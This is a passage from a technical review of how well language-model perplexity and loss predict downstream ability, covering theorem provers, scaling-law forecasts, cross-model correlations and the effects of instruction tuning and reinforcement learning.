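The extra training tasks probably explain this. Han and colleagues created nine kinds of task from parts of Lean's proof terms, such as predicting the next lemma, filling in a missing part of a proof or naming a theorem. These tasks teach a model about the library, but the loss in the table covers only the tactics that people wrote and the goals that they encountered. A prover searching on its own reaches many goals that no human proof contains.

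The Llemma experiments don't show whether models with lower perplexity produce more accepted formal proofs. Azerbayev and colleagues used perplexity to choose the proportions of papers, web pages and code in the training data, but they measured it on ordinary solutions to competition problems. Perplexity was 1.478 with the best mixture and 1.489 with the worst. The researchers didn't test whether the choice of mixture affected formal proving. The 7-billion-parameter model proved one more of the 244 miniF2F problems than the 34-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model had trained on four times as many tokens.

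In *Diffusion-Proof*, two models had almost the same distribution of losses on 190 correct proofs from another prover, but the diffusion model proved 11 more miniF2F problems. A separate correction model raised its total by another four, to 50%. These results do not clearly show that models with equal loss can differ in ability. Wang and colleagues measured loss one token at a time, whereas the diffusion model writes proofs in blocks of 32 tokens, so the losses describe a way of predicting that it does not use when it writes proofs. The lead of 11 problems is also small enough that chance may account for part of it.

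### Likely steps that lead nowhere

A step can be valid and probable without bringing the proof closer to completion. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, give the example of proving that

$$\sum_i\left(u_i\log\frac{u_i}{v_i}-u_i+v_i\right)\ge 0$$

for positive numbers u and v. Every term in the sum is at least zero. A model may split off the sum of the v's, which is a valid step and leaves one part that is obviously positive. But the other part can be negative. When u and v are both 1, for instance, its term is −1. A prover that then tries to show that each part is non-negative will never succeed, however many steps it spends.

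Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted a prover for competition mathematics to optimisation. Training it on formal versions of two textbooks made it prove fewer optimisation theorems. They conclude that perplexity does not track usefulness, because the model learned the textbooks' style and then proposed valid steps that did not lead to a proof.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the published perplexities come from the original model, before the extra training. That model's average perplexity was 3.20 on the convex analysis textbook, 2.88 on the real analysis textbook and 2.61 on proofs that provers had found by search. Training on the convex analysis proofs hurt the prover most, while training that included proofs found by the prover itself raised its success rate from 32% to 50%. Low perplexity under the original model was thus a reasonable guide to which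 proofs would make good training data. The experiment is better evidence that learning to predict a new corpus can hurt a prover than that perplexity is uninformative.

### Search and repeated attempts

A proof rate depends on the search procedure as well as the model. GPT-f starts with the theorem as its only open goal. To expand a goal, the model proposes 32 steps, the verifier discards the invalid ones, and the rest produce new goals. The program then expands the goal whose preceding steps have the highest combined probability. Each attempt expands up to 128 goals, so the model can propose up to 4,096 steps. The model's probabilities affect both the steps it proposes and the order in which the program expands the goals.

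Polu and Sutskever also trained the model to estimate whether a goal is provable and used these estimates to set the order instead. With the estimates, the 700-million-parameter model proved 47.2% of the theorems after two rounds of training on new proofs. A version trained on new proofs without the estimates proved 43.2%. Perplexity on human-written steps does not measure the quality of these estimates.

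They then varied only the number of attempts per theorem with the guided model:

| Attempts | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 47.3% |
| 8 | 51.3% |
| 16 | 54.1% |
| 32 | 56.5% |

Every row uses the same model, so the perplexity is the same throughout. The gain of 13.6 points is about equal to the difference between the smallest GPT-f model without pre-training and the best pre-trained one. Longer searches helped much less. With four attempts, doubling the number of expanded goals raised the proof rate only from 47.2% to 47.3%.

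Feedback from the checker can also help a model find a proof. *VERITAS* (2026) uses Lean's error messages to find the step that failed, keeps the verified steps before it and continues from there. In one example, all five initial proofs failed at the same inequality. The program kept the five steps before the inequality, and the model then proved it differently.

### How developers judge provers in 2025 and 2026

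Developers now rank provers by the share of theorems they prove within a stated number of attempts (pass@k). *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 93.0% on miniF2F with 2,048 attempts per problem. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, it solved 48 with 32 attempts, 59 with 64 and 93 with 2,048. An older prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved 43 with 32 attempts, but 57 when it could correct its proofs. A ranking at 32 attempts therefore depends on whether the rules allow corrections. *MathlibLemma* (2026) treats independent attempts and repair with feedback as separate tests and warns against comparing their scores directly.

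Scores on miniF2F are now too high to separate the best provers. *FATE* (2025) offers harder problems in algebra. *RLMEval* (2025) uses theorems from research projects, and the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved only 8.8% of them with 128 attempts at each, though this is a small model from 2025. *FormalProofBench* (2026) keeps its graduate-level problems private so that they don't end up in training data.

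Some researchers directly measure how well a model chooses lemmas. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) reports how many of the lemmas in the human-written proof appear among a model's top suggestions. It also reports the share of theorems that the full system proves. With the largest model, the system proved 33.3% of the test theorems. Combining the results from models of different sizes raised this to 37.3%, because the system proved some different theorems with each model.

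Researchers in this area now use perplexity mainly for training and diagnosis. Li and colleagues trained their prover to prefer steps from successful proofs over rejected ones, and gave less weight to tokens with high perplexity under an earlier version of the model. With this weighting, single-attempt success on their 400 optimisation problems rose from 31.0% to 36.3%, and success within 32 attempts from 52.0% to 54.3%.

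## Predicting task performance from loss as models grow

Developers want to know how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. They usually start from loss, because it falls more regularly than task scores rise. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, held-out loss closely follows

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Developers fit the constants to the losses of small models and then use the formula to predict the loss of a large one. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this formula to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens from experiments that used 300 times less compute.

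Loss is also less noisy than most task scores. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, whereas loss averages a continuous value over thousands or millions of tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on single tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models. Where the task results showed a clear optimum, the best batch size was nearly the same as for validation loss.

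*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that about three million characters of text were enough for a stable comparison of models. Drawing a new sample of web pages typically changed a model's score by only 0.002 bits per character.

### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Huang and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that lower loss goes with higher task scores across unrelated models. They tested 31 public models from many organisations, with different tokenizers, architectures and training data. To make the losses comparable, they measured bits per character, gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens and moved the window forward 512 tokens at a time. They used the newest text they could find, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

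| Ability | Text for measuring loss | Benchmarks | Correlation with average score | Typical error of a straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Programming | Python code from GitHub | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

Four of the twelve benchmarks take the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, which could make their correlation with loss circular. But the correlation was just as strong, at −0.951, on TriviaQA, where the model answers factual questions in its own words.

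The text used to measure loss has to match the task. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code, the correlation was much weaker. The question format also matters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they normally hid the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Showing the options raised the scores of the Yi and Qwen models by nearly 20 points on average, lowered Falcon 7B's by 14, and made the correlation with loss much weaker.

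Some models also score higher than would be expected from their loss. DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 32.0 on the programming benchmarks, compared with 30.4 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Yet Llama 2 had the lower loss on Python (0.287 bits per character versus 0.316). Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-Coder's training data included private material resembling the tests. They left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation because they gave suspiciously high probabilities to benchmark questions. Training on similar problems can therefore raise a model's score without lowering its loss on ordinary text by a corresponding amount.

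### Tasks that respond late

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test starts near chance and can't exceed 100%, so a straight line can't describe its whole relation to loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, traced the relation over a wider range. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens each, using the same tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints from all three runs on twelve tasks.

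On each task, the three models followed the same curve of score against loss. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger model that reached the same loss with less training. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Across successive checkpoints of the first three models, the correlation between loss and score was −0.99 on TriviaQA and HellaSwag and −0.87 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they would be if each point came from a separately trained model.

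On MMLU, GSM8K and two comparable Chinese tests, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The same turning point appeared on the two multiple-choice exams when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with graded scores, such as the probability of the correct option. Other developers can't use 2.2 as a threshold because it is specific to the study's text and tokenizer. But where such a turning point exists, a forecast of task scores can fail even when the loss forecast is perfect, because the scores of models with loss above the threshold give almost no information about the improvement below it.

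### From compute to loss to score

A common way to forecast a task score is to predict the loss first and then convert it. For the second step, Gadre and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{error rate}=\epsilon-k\cdot\text{perplexity}^{-\gamma}$$

with three constants fitted to smaller models. They predicted the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of its training compute. The average covers 17 tasks, which they chose from 46 because a model with 154 million parameters had already beaten chance on them by at least 10 points. That rule removes tasks on which small models show no progress, the hardest ones to forecast.

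Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict individual tasks. They trained 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four lengths of training. Their targets were a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, trained on 4 and 5 trillion tokens. The small models took about 1% of the compute of the two targets. Instead of loss on general text, the first step predicts the bits per byte of each task's correct answers. The second step converts this loss L to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

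$$\text{accuracy}=b+\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}$$

With a negative k, accuracy rises from b towards a + b as the loss falls, and the curve is steepest at L₀. In an invented example with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = −10 and L₀ = 0.8, lowering the loss from 1.30 to 1.25 raises accuracy from 25.5% to 25.8%, while lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 raises accuracy from 62.5% to 71.7%. An error of 0.05 in the loss forecast therefore changes the predicted accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points in the first case and 9 in the second.

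The forecasts were within 2 points for both targets on MMLU, HellaSwag and two tests of everyday reasoning. Over all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Predicting accuracy directly from the numbers of parameters and tokens, without first predicting loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points.

The best loss to use as the intermediate step depended on the task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, loss on the correct answers gave a relative error of 16.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, while ordinary loss on C4 web pages gave 1.4%. On HellaSwag, loss on the correct answers did better, with an error of 1.4% compared with 4.5% for C4 loss. Bhagia and colleagues could partly anticipate which tasks would have large forecast errors. The more a task's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a small model, the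 larger the error of the accuracy forecast tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82.

### How often the pattern breaks down

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

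The 39% figure is a good reason not to assume that any given task will follow a simple formula, but it isn't the share of tasks for which loss is informative. Lourie and colleagues count sudden jumps in performance as failures because jumps are hard to extrapolate, although a curve like the one Bhagia and colleagues use can describe a jump once the data include models past it. The largest models in the data have 6.9 billion parameters and modest amounts of training, so performance on some of the flat tasks might have improved with larger models or more training.

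Details of the test can also change the pattern. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data, but improved steadily in another group's experiments, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 with the same loss on C4 text. When Lourie and colleagues instead measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did better at the same loss. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so a C4 model has to be stronger overall to match a RedPajama model's loss on code, and is therefore better at answering questions about ordinary passages.

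### The effect of training data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which choices change the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from public models and some from models they had trained on FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 or The Pile. They plotted one loss against the other for each setting, changing one thing at a time.

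Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer moved it only a little when losses were measured in bits per byte. Replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, also moved it only a little. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on these tests. However, some public models trained on FineWeb-Edu did not fall on the curve, perhaps because they share parameters between their first and last layers.

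The conclusion is limited because success here is again measured by loss. On ARC-Challenge, a Mamba model's loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve closely even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build a research method on this result in *Small-Scale Experiments* and call the result the perplexity–capability correspondence. If the training data stays the same, a developer can compare designs by loss and expect the one with lower loss to do better on tasks. They tested this on two Transformer designs that differ in where they normalise their internal values. On several tasks that tiny models can partly solve, both designs showed the same trend of accuracy against loss. They also state that changing the data breaks the correspondence, but they rely on the earlier experiments for this claim.

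*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) appears to contradict them. It compares several strategies for expanding the training data and finds that runs from all strategies and model sizes lie on a single curve of task results against validation loss. This held for average accuracy on five tasks and for bits per byte on reference answers in mathematics, trivia and programming. Both results can be right, because the strategies probably changed the training text less than replacing C4 with The Pile does. The curve is still likely to move when a developer compares entirely different sources.

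### Equal loss with different results

Models trained on the same data can reach the same loss and still perform differently on tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed this with models that fill in missing words, as BERT does. The models were trained on artificial sentences produced by a random grammar, whose lowest possible loss, 3.196, could be calculated. The tasks were to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations.

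| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicts perfectly but does worst on the task, because it stores only the final probabilities and not the intermediate information that helps the classifier. On three artificial datasets, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues found that the better models were in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters raise it less.

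These differences matter only to someone who trains the model further or reads its internal representations, because two models that give every text the same probability also give the same answers to every prompt. The experiments show that models with the same loss can differ in how well they adapt to further training.

Models with similar average loss can also give different answers without any further training, because the average doesn't show how the loss is spread over problems. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, capture this with a measure called the coverage profile. Write π for the true distribution of responses and π̂ for the model. For N attempts, the measure is

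$$\text{Cov}_N=\Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

where x is a prompt and y a response drawn from the true distribution. It is the share of cases in which the model makes the response at least N times too unlikely, so lower is better. Suppose each problem has a single correct solution, to which the true distribution gives probability one, and compare two invented models:

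| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct solution | 0.05 on every problem | 0.9 on 80% of problems, one in a million on the rest |
| Average loss per solution, in nats | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Solved with one attempt | 5% | 72% |
| Solved within 100 attempts | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0% | 20% |

B has the lower loss and does much better with one attempt, but A solves far more problems when given 100 attempts. This matters for reinforcement learning because it can only strengthen solutions the model sometimes produces.

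In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the model's divergence from the true distribution fell steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Both measures predicted success about equally well when the model had a few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when the model had many. Coverage is hard to use in practice because nobody knows the true distribution of ordinary text. They also partly defend training on loss by proving that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage under certain assumptions.

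### Strong correlations overall, weak ones among similar models

Loss can have a correlation of −0.93 with task performance across all models without predicting which of two models of the same size will perform better. The following invented dataset has four models of each size, listed in the same order in both columns.

| Size | Bits per byte | Task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.79, 0.79, 0.81, 0.81 | 38, 42, 38, 42 |
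| Medium | 0.69, 0.69, 0.71, 0.71 | 50, 54, 50, 54 |
| Large | 0.59, 0.59, 0.61, 0.61 | 62, 66, 62, 66 |

Across the twelve models the correlation is −0.97, but within each size it is exactly zero. The overall covariance of loss and score is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(\text{loss},\text{score})=\underbrace{\text{average covariance within a size}}_{0}+\underbrace{\text{covariance of the size averages}}_{-0.8}$$

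Larger models have both lower loss and higher scores, and that alone produces the strong correlation.

Even if loss mattered equally at every scale, its correlation with the score would weaken as the models' losses became more similar. Suppose each reduction of 0.01 bits per byte raises the score by 1.2 points, and everything else adds random differences with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation is −0.98 if the models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.08 bits per byte, and −0.51 if they have a standard deviation of 0.01.

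The published scores of Huang and colleagues show the same effect. On knowledge and common sense, the correlation is −0.81 among the seven models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, and −0.67 without Mistral 7B. It is only −0.31 among the six largest models, but their average scores all lie within 2.2 points of each other, which leaves little difference to predict. In programming, the correlation is −0.95 among the eleven models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, a group that mixes code specialists with general models and has losses from 0.262 to 0.393 bits per character. The correlation therefore depends on how far apart the losses are, whether or not the models differ in size. The weak correlations among models that differ only in their tokenizer fit this explanation, though the tokenizer can also change the loss without changing the answers.

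### Which comparisons the evidence supports

Loss is most reliable for comparing checkpoints of one run, because the data, tokenizer and design stay the same. Du and colleagues' results support this for large changes in loss on tasks that have begun to improve. A lower average loss doesn't guarantee progress on every kind of text, as the C4 model's results in *Paloma* show.

Losses from separate runs are also comparable if the runs use the same data and tokenizer, but small differences in loss are a poor guide to accuracy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight ways of training a model with 150 million parameters. Every method that altered the training examples had a lower loss than ordinary training and beat its average accuracy of 41.0%. But ranking the methods by loss gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy.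 A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 percentage points of average accuracy, which is too little to rank methods on noisy tests.

Comparing models from different families requires loss per byte or character, measured with equal context on text that suits the task. We can use Huang and colleagues' figures to estimate how large a difference in loss must be to show which model is better. On knowledge tests, a reduction of 0.01 bits per character was associated with a gain of about 1.4 points. A typical model's score is 1.9 points from the fitted line, so if the deviations are independent, the predicted difference between two models is typically off by about 2.7 points. A gap of 0.04 bits per character, which corresponds to about 5.6 points, is therefore good evidence that one model is better, but a gap of 0.01 is not. For example, the gap between Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B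 is only 0.007, which suggests a difference of 1 point, but Mistral scored 6 points higher.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

All these comparisons are between base models, which are trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train a model on examples of good responses (instruction tuning), and often use reinforcement learning to improve how its responses score with a judge or an automatic check. This further training can make the model more useful while worsening its perplexity on ordinary text.

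Suppose that on web pages a quiz question is followed by its answer 30% of the time, by another question 40% of the time and by something else 30% of the time. A base model that matches these frequencies has an expected loss of 1.57 bits on what comes next. After tuning, the model answers 98% of the time and reduces the other two probabilities in proportion. Its expected loss on the web pages rises to 4.65 bits, but a user who asks the question nearly always gets an answer.

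Reinforcement learning has this effect by design. A common version maximises the reward r minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each response y to a prompt x by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)=\frac{P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss on a given response changes by log Z(x) − r(x,y)/β, so it rises for every response whose reward is below β log Z(x), however common that response is in human writing.

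The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B has a loss 0.26 bits per token higher than the base model's, according to the C4 perplexities in *LogbQuant* and *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*. Differences between the two papers' procedures may account for part of the gap.

The clearest evidence of greater usefulness comes from other models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning from human preferences made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size. The training also lowered scores on some other tasks, but the researchers could reverse most of these declines. An earlier study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), found that models scored slightly lower on the word-prediction test LAMBADA when given a prompt asking for helpful and honest behaviour, or when trained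 to act as if they had been given it.

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) measures both perplexity and response quality, comparing the public instruction-tuned version of the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 with a version tuned on text from each of three test datasets. The public version had higher perplexity on all three (8.5 against 7.4, 19.8 against 19.2, and 34.3 against 25.1), but an automatic judge preferred its responses on the first two. The other version's lower perplexity is expected because it was tuned on similar text, and the judge is only a substitute for real users.

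Lower perplexity can still accompany better results after this kind of training. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) adds contextual or dictionary material to the data for later training and compares each model with one trained without that material. The correlation between improvements in perplexity and improvements in accuracy was 0.38 for models trained with contextual material and 0.30 for those trained with dictionary material. Some models improved on one measure and got worse on the other.

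### Choosing a base model for further training

The base model with the lowest loss may not be the best one to train further. Han, Bordt and colleagues (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026) trained base models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. They then trained each one on six sets of reasoning problems with worked solutions.

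| Base model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with lowest loss | Weight decay with best average score after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

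In four of the five cases, a base model with higher loss gave the best final result. Han and colleagues tested only a few values, so the true optima may lie closer together, but the direction was consistent. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that optimizer settings hardly matter, but they tested models before any further training, so the two findings are compatible. The result also fits the artificial experiments of Liu and colleagues, in which models with the same loss were not equally easy to adapt.

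Further training can also erase differences in loss. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) studies models trained on data that stays with several separate owners. The models' perplexities differed substantially, but most of the differences disappeared after the researchers trained all the parameters on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. When several base models have similar losses, briefly training each on the intended task is therefore a better way to choose between them than measuring their losses more precisely.
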